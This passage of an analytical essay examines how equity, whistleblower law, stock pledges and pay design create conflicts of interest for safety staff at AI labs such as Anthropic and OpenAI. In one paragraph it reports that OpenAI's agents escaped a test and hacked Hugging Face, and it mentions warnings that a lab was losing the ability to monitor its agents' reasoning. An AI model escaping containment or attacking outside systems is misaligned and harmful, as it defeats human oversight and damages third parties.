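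METR is a nonprofit, so telling it about a concern doesn't count as reporting to a regulator under SB 53 or the federal bill. Korbak also says he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Those warnings could qualify for protection if he gave them to someone with authority to fix the problem and had reasonable cause to believe it posed a catastrophic danger. None of the three has publicly described a legal claim or said how much equity they lost.

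Suppose the researcher in the example wins her case two years after her dismissal, with the share price unchanged and a six-month cliff. If she had stayed, another $2.4 million would have vested by then, leaving $1.4 million unvested. If the court treats the lost stock as back pay, Dodd-Frank or the federal bill would double the $2.4 million to $4.8 million. If the court treats it as an ordinary loss, she could still recover $2.4 million under Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 or the federal bill, but she might recover nothing for it under Dodd-Frank, which doesn't list general damages. Reinstatement should let the last $1.4 million vest. Without reinstatement, a court would have to guess how long she would have stayed.

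Gitau and colleagues call the case law on unvested equity unsettled, and want the bill to name equity among its remedies. Employees have some favourable precedent. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age-discrimination case, a federal appeals court let a dismissed executive recover the gains he would have made on his stock options if he had kept his job. Labs can point to their equity plans, which commonly include a term that employees have no claim to forfeited awards, even if their dismissal was unlawful. The federal bill would override that term because it bars contracts from waiving its remedies.

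### Resigning in protest

An employee who resigns in protest usually gets nothing for her unvested stock. Whistleblower laws compensate employees for retaliation, and an employer that withholds the stock after she resigns is only applying the contract she agreed to, which required her to stay until the stock vested.

California's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). A stockbroker had taken part of his pay as restricted stock, which he would lose if he resigned within two years. He resigned early and argued that the company was withholding his wages. The court ruled that he hadn't earned the stock, because he hadn't stayed the two years. His claim was stronger than most lab employees' would be, since he had given up cash for the shares.

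A resignation can count as a dismissal if the employer forced it, which lawyers call constructive discharge. In California, the employer must have deliberately created or knowingly allowed working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to leave. The test comes from *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), in which an employee complained about illegal practices, later received a poor performance review and resigned. He lost because one poor review was not enough to make conditions intolerable.

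A researcher may well have a case if, after she reports a danger, her employer halves her pay and takes away her projects, and her manager shouts at her every week. She probably doesn't if she leaves because the company ignored her report, even if the danger was real. Courts look at how the employer treated her, though she may find it intolerable to help build something she thinks could kill people. Coxon resigned over the race to build superintelligence and hasn't said that Anthropic mistreated him, so he would have had no claim to his unvested grant.

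This rule has a reasonable justification. If the law compensated employees who resign in protest, courts would have to decide which protests qualified, and anyone about to leave for a better job would have a motive to claim they were protesting. However, the rule also rewards a researcher for staying until the company fires her. She could instead report the danger to a regulator before leaving, but that protects her unvested stock only if the company retaliates.

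### Telling the press about a lawful danger

An employee who tells a journalist about conduct that is dangerous but legal has the least protection. Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank, SB 53 and the federal bill do not include the press among the recipients of protected reports. If her lab dismisses her for speaking to the journalist, she will probably lose her unvested stock and have no claim to recover it. US labour law protects employees who speak out together about their own pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a warning about danger to the public.

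Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Labs can fairly object to anything much broader, because a researcher who describes a model's weakness in a newspaper might help someone exploit it, and she could be wrong about the danger. A regulator can check her claim in private first, but that only helps if the regulator has the power to act, which it often doesn't when the conduct is legal.

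Some dangerous conduct that labs and their staff assume is legal may be illegal. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues thought it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. In November California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on a law specific to AI. If the state wins, section 1102.5 should protect an employee who reports similar recklessness to the authorities in future, as long as she has reasonable cause to think it illegal. It still wouldn't protect her if she told only a newspaper.

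### Whether a company can cancel vested equity

A company that cancels vested equity can't rely on the argument that won for Citigroup, because the employee has already done the work. The main dispute is whether the law treats the equity as wages or as an investment with conditions attached.

In California, an employer can't take back wages it has paid, or refuse to pay wages it owes until the employee signs away her claims. If equity counted as wages, OpenAI's demand for a signed release would have been plainly unlawful. But in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under California's ban on taking wages back. It let IBM pursue a former employee who had made over $900,000 from his options and then joined a competitor.

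Delaware, whose law governs many companies' equity agreements, is even friendlier to employers. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), its Supreme Court enforced an agreement that let a partnership withhold millions of dollars from former partners who joined competitors. The court reasoned that the partners were free to compete and only gave up a benefit by doing so. That December, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it applied the same approach to an ordinary company seeking to recover the proceeds of a former manager's RSUs.

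OpenAI could have argued by analogy that its former employees were free to criticise it and would only have lost their units by doing so. The analogy has weaknesses. Unlike OpenAI's agreements, the Delaware ones stated from the start what people must not do. A Californian can also usually refuse to have another state's law decide a dispute with her employer, unless her own lawyer negotiated that term. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that even narrow bans on competing are void, which undercuts part of *Bajorek*. None of these cases concerned a ban on criticism, so a court could have gone either way.

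No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's clause. Daniel Kokotajlo risked vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million, and if OpenAI had cancelled it, his case might have led to a ruling. In May 2024 the company promised not to cancel anyone's units, so nobody had to sue. If it broke that promise, former employees could argue that they had relied on it when they spoke.

Canceling equity would sometimes be unlawful regardless of what a court decided about wages. A company can't cancel equity because someone reported a securities violation to the SEC, and SB 53 bars labs from enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A former employee who publishes a critical essay has neither protection, so she would have to rely on the less certain arguments about wages and fairness.

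## Pledging and donating equity

A safety researcher who wants to depend less on her stock can give some of it away. If she donates half, she gains half as much when the price rises, but her charities gain too. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company adds its own shares to the ones they donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. With those added shares, the charities' gain can be several times the one she gave up.

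### From a pledge to a grant

Giving away stock usually takes several steps, which can be years apart. The employee first pledges to give certain shares later, and she still owns them until she transfers them. When she is able to, she transfers the shares to a charity, often to a donor-advised fund, which is a charitable account whose donor can't take anything back but can recommend which charities receive grants. The organisation that runs the fund can legally refuse a recommendation, though it rarely does. If the employer offers a match, it gives shares of its own in proportion to hers.

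A charity receives more if an employee donates shares than if she sells them and donates the cash. Suppose her shares cost her $3 each for tax purposes and now trade at $83. If she sells one, the federal government takes up to $16 in capital gains tax, leaving as little as $67 to give. If she donates the share instead, the charity can sell it for the full $83, and she can usually deduct that amount from her taxable income, up to a yearly limit.

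The charity's money depends on Anthropic's share price until someone sells the shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. After that, a donor-advised fund could sell donated shares within days or hold them for years, since US law sets no deadline for these funds to pay out. Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides such funds and works with Anthropic. América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica* reports that he expects people in AI to give quickly because they already see AI's effects. He may be right, but his business depends on people opening these funds.

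### Anthropic's match

Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to 50% of their vested shares, and the company gives three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to 25%, and the company matches them one for one. Mint reports these terms, citing CNBC. Anthropic advertised the three-to-one match to recruits in 2022, and early staff kept it when the company reduced the offer for new hires.

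América TeVé reports that Anthropic makes the match in Class N shares. These generally carry no vote, but they convert to ordinary Class A shares when transferred to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity can sell them to the public. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimates that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could be worth about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

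Those two estimates are consistent if about $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the three-to-one match and $8 billion for the one-to-one match. Few of today's staff had joined by May 2024, so a small group of early hires probably made around two-thirds of the pledges by value.

It isn't clear how firmly a pledge binds the employee. One lab employee has publicly called theirs binding, while UA.News notes that the total depends on whether people fulfil their commitments. On the company's side, Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic recorded a large non-cash expense for the giving. Companies generally record a promised donation as an expense once the promise is unconditional, so Anthropic apparently regards at least part of the match as already owed.

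OpenAI's staff have had less freedom to donate their equity. Under the 2024 terms described earlier, a former employee would have needed the company's permission even to give her units away.

### The founders' pledges and the company's fund

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a total of $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding as 241 million to 245 million shares, or about $20 billion. Each would give about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

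A 10% fall in the share price would hardly affect the daily life of a founder who keeps $4 billion, but it would cost that founder's charities $1.6 billion. Most of the financial conflict that remains for the founders after the pledge therefore comes from the money they have promised to charity.

They haven't given most of it yet, and the lock-up prevents them from selling most of their stock before late 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The money also needn't go to AI safety. América TeVé reports that, according to the Treasury Secretary, at least one co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

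Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, into a Public Benefit Fund. UA.News reports that the fund's stake grows by two percentage points each time the company's valuation rises more than 50% above the IPO price, with the next threshold at $124.50 a share. At $83, the fund holds about $70 billion of stock. If the price passed $124.50, it would hold 7% of the company, worth almost $150 billion. A 50% rise in the share price would roughly double the fund's value, which gives employees who expect the fund to do a lot of good another reason to want the price to rise.

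### What Class E shares let employees decide

Employees who pledge stock also get votes through Anthropic's Class E shares, which carry only voting rights and closely track the stock that employees have pledged. Founders can't hold these shares. NDTV Profit reports that the votes cover "limited matters" but doesn't list them. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the most important power is that employees and founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

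This trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects and removes a majority of the board's directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but the directors it elects could. The founders control general shareholder matters through a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes.

If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust, employees can withhold them. A safety researcher who thought the trustees were right to resist a reckless plan could vote to support them. Ordinary employees at most companies have no comparable power. However, it wouldn't let staff delay a particular product, because managers and the board decide that.

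The votes also go to people with a large financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose trustees with no such interest so that someone could judge its conduct without thinking about the share price. The employees who could help overrule them hold stock worth millions of dollars, and the earliest hires probably have about two-thirds of the votes, if votes closely follow pledges. Jacob Coxon, who left before any of his equity vested, would have had no stock to pledge.

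A supermajority of Anthropic's investors may also be able to terminate the trust, according to a Fortune (2026) report from June, months before the prospectus became public. It is unclear how that power fits with the employees' votes.

Class E shares expire when the Class F share does. According to Astera, under the final prospectus the expiry process begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, and the company takes back the Class F share after another 450 days. Employees would therefore keep their votes for about 18 months after the number of eligible founders fell below three. After that, the trust could still appoint directors, but employees could no longer help overrule it.

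### Whether giving removes the conflict

An employee with $10 million of vested stock who joined Anthropic early enough for the better match could pledge half of it. Anthropic would add $15 million to her $5 million, so she would direct $20 million to charity and keep $5 million. The total that depends on the share price would rise from $10 million to $25 million.

| | No pledge | 25% pledged, one-to-one match | 50% pledged, three-to-one match |
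| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She keeps | $10 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| She directs to charity | $0 | $5 million | $20 million |
| Total that depends on the price | $10 million | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Her own loss if the price falls by 20% | $2 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Her charities' loss if the price falls by 20% | $0 | $1 million | $4 million |

Her personal conflict has halved. Whether her total interest in Anthropic's success has grown depends on how much she cares about the charities. Let w be the value she puts on a dollar for her charities compared with a dollar for herself. Her stake, in millions of dollars, is then

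S = 5 + 20w

Her stake before the pledge was 10, if she had no plans to give. The pledge increases it if w is above 0.25, meaning she values a dollar of charity at more than 25 cents of her own money. For a later hire, the stake after pledging is 7.5 + 5w, which is an increase if w is above 0.5.

Most people who pledge probably pass this test. An early hire gives up $5 million so that charities can have $20 million. If she does this for the charities' sake, her w must be at least 0.25, and by the same reasoning a later hire's must be at least 0.5. An employee who pledges out of concern for the cause therefore has at least as large a stake in the share price as she had before.

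But people might also pledge for the tax deduction, the votes or the good opinion of colleagues who have already pledged. Giving reduces the conflict most for people who care least about where the money goes. If an employee's w is only 0.1, for example, her stake falls from 10 to 7.

Most people would care much less about a tenth million for themselves than about the first. But if a charity can use each additional million about as well as the last, an altruistic employee has nearly as much reason to want the twentieth million for it as the first. She may therefore still care strongly about the share price at a level of wealth where a selfish colleague would care much less.

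### The harm an altruist also counts

The obvious reply is that someone who cares enough about strangers to give them millions of dollars also cares whether her employer's products kill them. This is a good reply, and it may be decisive for the worst catastrophes, because her charities would have nobody left to help if AI killed everyone.

It works less well for smaller accidents. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the lab's value, and fixing it would lower the share price by 3%. Suppose our early hire's charities can save a life for every $5,000. Delaying the launch would cost them $600,000, or 120 lives. Launching would carry a 1% chance of losing all $20 million, an expected loss of 40 lives, plus 1% of the number of people the accident would kill. If she only counted lives, she would prefer to launch unless the accident would kill more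 than 8,000 people.

She might also count what her colleagues' charities would lose. Staff and Anthropic may give $76 billion through the match, and by the same calculation, she should favor launching unless the accident would kill about 30 million people. No group of charities could spend that much at $5,000 a life, so the real figure would be far lower. Most people also think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and anyone who does should give the accident more weight. Still, an employee who compares only the numbers of lives lost and saved could persuade herself to accept a very dangerous launch.

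Her answer also depends on the 1%, which nobody can measure. If she persuades herself that the figure is 0.1%, the accident would have to kill 116,000 people, even on the smaller sum that counts only her own charities. She might make this error more easily for malaria patients than for a bigger house, because someone who would be ashamed to let her own fortune affect a safety decision may see nothing wrong with considering the patients' interests. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues described earlier, advisers gave biased private valuations even when their pay didn't depend on the price.

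### Resigning before the match

The match also gives an altruistic employee more to lose by resigning. The researcher who joined in March 2025 would forfeit $14.2 million of unvested stock if she left at the listing. If she stayed until it vested, she could pledge a quarter of it, about $3.6 million, and Anthropic would add the same amount. Resigning would therefore cost her and her charities $17.8 million in total.

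An early hire with the same $14.2 million unvested, perhaps from later top-up grants, could have pledged half of it and had Anthropic match the pledge with $21.3 million. If the match covers those grants, leaving would cost her and her charities $35.5 million, two and a half times the unvested stock. Someone who values charity as highly as her own money would find the combined sum much harder to give up than the stock alone.

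The match gives employees a strong reason to stay if leaving forfeits it on shares they have pledged but not yet transferred. In that case, an early hire with $5 million pledged would cost her charities $15 million by resigning before she could make the transfer, even though all her stock had vested. She would therefore have a strong reason to wait until spring 2027. She has no such reason if the company pays the match regardless, and the expense Anthropic has recorded is slight evidence that it does.

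### Nonprofits that depend on lab stock

According to TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions, much of the money will probably go to groups associated with AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of giving. Coefficient Giving, a large funder in both areas, has given more than $8 billion since 2014 across global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. Staff pledges and the match total $76 billion, over nine times as much.

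A safety nonprofit that relies on this money shares some of the donors' exposure to the company's share price. Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $10 million a year, 60% of it from people who hold Anthropic stock and give a fixed fraction of it. If the share price halves, the nonprofit loses $3 million a year and may have to dismiss staff. The price could well halve just after a serious accident, when independent safety work would be most useful. Selling donated shares on receipt protects the money the nonprofit already has, but next year's donations still depend on the share price.

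Anthropic is worth over $1 trillion, so one nonprofit's criticism is unlikely to move its share price, and the nonprofit would have little reason to stay quiet to protect the value of its donors' shares. It has more reason to worry about offending those donors. If it accuses Anthropic of recklessness, the employees who fund it may take this personally and give to someone else next year, even if nobody at the company tells them to.

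But this money comes from thousands of people who each choose their own charities, and they don't all agree with the company. A safety researcher who is frightened by what she sees at work might fund Anthropic's harshest critics, opposing the company without quitting. A nonprofit with fifty such donors is probably more independent than one with a grant from Anthropic itself.

Donations could also make it easier for safety staff to leave the labs. One per cent of the $76 billion would pay for 380 independent safety researchers for ten years, at $200,000 a year each before overheads. Those jobs wouldn't replace anyone's unvested stock, but they would give people who have already vested a lot of stock another place to do safety work.

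Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the large donors who founded Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally benefit from it, América TeVé reports. This addresses their private gain, but while the nonprofit holds the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's value.

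### What individual employees do with their stock

Few employees have published how they handle their own equity. One who has is the lab employee with the binding pledge of half their stock, who said in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 post about joining Anthropic that they expected to donate most of the rest too. If they had $10 million in stock, received the three-to-one match on the pledged half, and gave away four-fifths of the other half, they would keep $1 million and charity would receive $24 million. The total that depended on the share price would still be $25 million, but only 4% of it would be theirs.

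Beth Barnes, by contrast, sold all her OpenAI equity because of her work at METR. After the sale, OpenAI's share price could no longer affect her wealth or how much she could give.

If an early Anthropic employee did the same, her charities would receive less money. If she sold $5 million of stock that had cost her almost nothing and donated the proceeds, they would receive about $4 million after federal tax. If she pledged the same stock, they would receive $20 million. Selling would leave her with less reason to favour the company, but the more she cares about the charities, the harder it is to choose.

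## Paying and governing safety staff differently

An employee who sells or donates her stock addresses only her own conflict of interest, since her colleagues may keep their shares. A lab could instead change the pay terms for all its safety staff, or leave some decisions to people who own no stock.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known demands for change are in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published on 4 June 2024, six of them anonymously. Three prominent AI researchers from outside the labs, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

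The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked labs to accept four principles:

1. The lab won't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
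3. It will let them raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle addresses company control over vested equity. The word "hindering" is broad enough to cover excluding a critic from a share sale as well as cancelling her stock. But the letter doesn't mention unvested equity, so a lab could accept all four principles and still keep what a researcher forfeits when she resigns in protest.

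The AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* partly credits the letter with ending OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on criticism, but both companies had started dropping them before the letter appeared. The letter may have had more influence on OpenAI's decision later that June to give former employees the same limit as current staff in share sales. Google accepted part of the first principle only in November 2026, when it removed the lifetime ban on criticism from its contracts for new hires.

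Progress on the second principle is harder to judge. The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline when the letter came out, but a company hotline isn't a verifiably anonymous route to a regulator or an outside expert. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared what seven AI companies had published about their whistleblowing policies by July 2025. OpenAI had published its full policy. Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had published fragments, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published nothing. The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its policy, after similar steps by Anthropic. It also reports that both companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they might expose trade secrets.

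No lab appears to have accepted the fourth principle. Labs can fairly object that an employee who loses an internal argument may sincerely conclude that the process has failed, and then publish confidential information that could help someone misuse a model. The letter partly answers this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, which gives labs a reason to build one.

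### Better terms for people who leave

A lab could publish its exit paperwork so that recruits can read it before they accept equity, which OpenAI's recruits couldn't do. Publishing it costs almost nothing, and a clause that forfeits vested stock probably wouldn't last long if every candidate could show it to a lawyer. Better still, because an equity agreement is harder to reverse than a policy, the agreement could bar the company from cancelling former employees' stock or excluding them from share sales because of what they say.

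Several labs have adopted shorter cliffs, which help only in the first year, and then only a little. Even with monthly vesting and no cliff, Jacob Coxon would have left Anthropic with a twelfth of a four-year grant.

Continued vesting would help far more. Many companies already let people who retire, become disabled or are made redundant keep some unvested stock, and a lab could extend this to people who resign over safety. No prominent proposal seems to include this. For the researcher who joined Anthropic in March 2025, a further 12 months of vesting would be worth $6.1 million at the listing price, less than half of the $14.2 million she'd forfeit by resigning.

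Someone would have to decide which resignations qualified. The company has an interest in saying no, and an employee leaving for a better job has an interest in claiming a safety motive. An outside panel could decide, or the lab could avoid the question by giving the same terms to all safety staff after, say, two years' service. Either way, the lab would be paying people to leave, and it might lose safety researchers whose work it needs.

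If the stock kept vesting month by month after she left, the company could threaten to stop it, which would recreate the power that OpenAI gave up in 2024. To avoid this, the company would have to hand over the shares on her last day or put them with an independent trustee. She would still be exposed to the share price until she could sell.

### Paying safety staff in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, proposes giving no stock to the people who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. It argues that almost everyone at frontier AI labs whose job is to warn of danger stands to lose a lot of money by doing so, and that paying them in cash would avoid this.

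Cash pay mainly affects exposure, and it reduces forfeiture only if the lab pays the money as people earn it. A lab that promised $1 million in cash over four years, vesting monthly, would still have golden handcuffs on its staff, but the amount they would forfeit by leaving wouldn't grow with the company. The researcher in the example would forfeit $583,000 by resigning after 20 months, instead of $14.2 million.

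She would also have given up a grant that became worth $24.4 million. Few people would have chosen the cash in hindsight, and some wouldn't choose it now. Joe Carlsmith raises a related practical objection in the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. If labs paid safety staff much less than other researchers, the work would attract fewer people, especially those who care somewhat about safety but also care about money. He thinks many strong AI researchers may be like this. He distinguishes paying safety staff less from paying them cash of comparable value, and from informally pressuring them to take a large pay cut voluntarily.

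A lab could afford to give evaluators comparable pay in cash. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity for 100 evaluators would cost about $57 million a year in cash, or $150 million at OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million each. Anthropic held about $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and $150 million is about 0.13% of that.

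Deciding who counts as an evaluator would be harder. An alignment researcher may spend one month testing a model for release and the next improving it. If pay changed with each move, people would avoid switching roles, and labs might find it convenient to define evaluators narrowly. Executives usually have more influence over a release than any evaluator, and they hold more stock.

A commenter in the same discussion, who in the end favours cash, raises a more interesting objection. When an evaluator who owns stock recommends stopping a launch, her recommendation is more credible because everyone can see that she'll lose money too. Colleagues also regard her as one of them. If evaluators were paid separately, other staff might see them as outsiders with nothing to lose, and might take their warnings less seriously.

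Another commenter replied that a company shouldn't need such signals. An evaluator should estimate the risk, and the company should then do what it had already committed to do at that level of risk. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, the company's risk management is broken. The first commenter agreed but doubted that labs would have such a system, and that doubt seems realistic.

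Whether stock helps or hurts a safety researcher's credibility probably depends on her audience. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, a commenter suggests that stock helps inside the company, where a researcher can tell colleagues that she will lose money along with them. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest, and many already believe that warnings about extinction are good for business. Stock might therefore help a researcher persuade her own engineering team, but it would hurt her when she testifies to Congress. She can't easily get the advantage with both audiences, since testimony is public and her colleagues will know how she is paid.

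### Whether stock makes staff care about the long term

As the earlier example of a risky launch showed, owners have a financial reason to prevent only the harm that the company would pay for. This weakens the argument for equity that owners want the company to survive. According to International Business Times, Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Shareholders normally can't lose more than the value of their stock, so victims and governments would bear the rest.

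Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested ways to correct this. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award them a huge prize. Someone replied that this would exclude anyone without other income and leave the rest open to pressure from whoever supported them in the meantime. Both schemes also need a judge, and an evaluator who prevents a catastrophe may never be able to prove that it would have happened.

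A third suggestion was to make the people who control or finance AI development personally liable. Shareholders in many US banks faced similar liability until the 1930s. If their bank failed, they could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. Such a rule would give owners a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but it might also give safety researchers who own stock a new reason to hide them.

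Banks and auditors offer two other models. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff according to how well they do that job and independently of the results of the business units they check. For staff whose work materially affects a bank's risks, bonuses can't exceed salary, or twice salary with shareholders' approval. If it counted as a bonus, an average OpenAI equity award of $1.5 million would exceed even the higher limit for someone on a $500,000 salary.

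But the directive lets control staff hold bank stock. Senior control staff with large bonuses generally have to receive at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments, and the bank has to defer at least 40% of the bonus for four years or more. European lawmakers wanted these employees to be independent of a trading desk and still care whether the bank survived. The distinction between desk and bank would mean little at Anthropic, where most of the company's value depends on one family of models. No prominent proposal would apply the rule to AI labs.

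US audit rules are much stricter about stock. The SEC doesn't consider an accounting firm independent if anyone on the audit team, or their spouse or dependants, owns even one share of the client. The ban also covers partners in the lead partner's office who don't work on the audit. Someone who inherits shares has at most 30 days to dispose of them once they know about them and are free to sell.

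This too is only a comparison for a lab's own employees, since the LessWrong post would change how labs pay evaluators but wouldn't make evaluators sell any stock they already have. An outside evaluator is closer to an auditor than an in-house safety researcher is. A ban on stock also doesn't remove bias. The auditors Moore and colleagues tested worked under rules of this kind and still favoured the company they imagined had hired them.

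### Selling early

A lab could let safety staff sell more of their vested stock than other employees, and sell it sooner. Their wealth would then depend less on the lab's value, and a private lab would have less control over them. Labs already run share sales for everyone, but no prominent proposal would give safety staff priority. Doing so would cost a lab little, although other employees might resent it.

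Commenters on Carlsmith's move wanted him to refuse equity altogether, or at least not own any while he helps to decide how Claude should behave. One thought people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too. Carlsmith takes the conflict of interest seriously, but he planned to accept the equity for now, manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the stock lose its value, and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He gave weight to how much he could donate, but also to security, his family and the freedom to pay for his own projects.

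An Anthropic employee in the same discussion doubted that selling would change much, believing that friends, status and a stable job biased them far more than stock did. They had considered irrevocably committing all of their equity to donations, mainly so that the company would have one visibly unbiased employee. They said they had never noticed the money affecting them when they argued internally for something costly to Anthropic. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiments on private valuations support both of them, since advisers were biased even without a financial stake and underestimated their own bias.

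Voluntary sales can also worry colleagues and investors. If the head of a safety team sells all her equity just before a launch, they may wonder whether she knows of a problem. A fixed sales schedule for the whole team, like Anthropic's preset trading plans, would avoid this.

Capital gains tax is another obstacle. US officials who have to sell assets because of a conflict of interest can get a certificate that lets them postpone this tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. Lab staff have no such relief.

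### Disclosing what staff own

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. A safety researcher could state her holdings when she publishes a paper, testifies or advises a government. Readers of a lab's paper already know who employs the authors and may guess that they own stock, but they can't tell whether it is worth $50,000 or $50 million.

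Medical researchers with US Public Health Service grants have to report such interests to their universities. For a listed company, they must report if their stock and any payments over the past year total more than $5,000. For a private company, they must report any stock. The university decides whether there is a conflict and how to manage it. The rule is a condition of the grants, which lab staff don't receive, so it doesn't apply to them.

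The evidence on disclosure is discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When they disclosed this, people discounted their advice too little. The advisers also exaggerated more, partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because they felt that having warned people made it acceptable to exaggerate. Cain and colleagues concluded that disclosure can make matters worse.

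*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a later paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), reports experiments on these two reasons for exaggerating and on a remedy. People corrected better for biased advice when they saw unbiased advice next to it. This suggests that publishing an outside evaluator's safety assessment of an AI model alongside the lab's own would help readers more than a note about the lab authors' shares.

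Other experiments found that disclosure helped. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Lab staff are more likely to be sincerely biased, so the experiments in which disclosure did harm are probably the better guide to them. Reputation might still restrain a researcher who has to work with the same people for years. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and argue that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But a government that wants to know what a lab's unreleased model can do has few people to ask besides the lab's staff.

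Nutrition research suggests that industry ties may also affect how people interpret unclear evidence, which safety evaluators constantly have to do. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. In 13 of them, authors had conflicts of interest that the article didn't disclose. Reviews by authors with industry ties reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 cases, compared with one of the other nine. Yet only four of those 22 had clearly favourable results. The main difference was in how authors interpreted unclear evidence, though the sample is small and companies may choose to work with researchers who already agree with them.

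Don Moore, who worked on both the jar experiments and the private valuations, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that "we really ought to look more at eliminating" conflicts. Disclosure is still useful, because a lab can't keep shareholders out of a decision unless it knows who they are. Publishing exact amounts would invite theft and harassment, so a lab could publish broad bands instead.

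### Keeping shareholders out of release decisions

US federal officials commit a crime if they take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. They can sell the asset or recuse themselves from the matter. A long-standing exemption lets them take part while holding up to $15,000 of listed stock in companies that are parties to the matter.

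This rule already affects people who leave labs for the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A former OpenAI employee who works there can't easily sell her private stock, and the $15,000 exemption doesn't cover it. Unless she gets a waiver, she has to stay out of decisions about OpenAI, which is probably the company she knows best.

The same rule is only a comparison here, and it would be unworkable inside a lab. At the IPO price, $15,000 buys 180 Anthropic shares, and nearly all of the company's employees probably hold far more. Almost everyone would have to recuse themselves, including the people who understand the model.

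A lab could instead have researchers with stock run the tests and present the results, while people without stock decide whether to release the model. Medical reviewers do something similar. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting reviews of existing studies, recommends that reviewers explain how they managed their competing interests. It gives the example of a reviewer who wrote one of the studies and therefore didn't assess that study for bias.

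### Trustees and outside evaluators

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, comes closest to this. But the trustees choose directors rather than deciding on releases, and those directors may own stock. Most of what the trustees know about a model must also come from people whose wealth depends on it.

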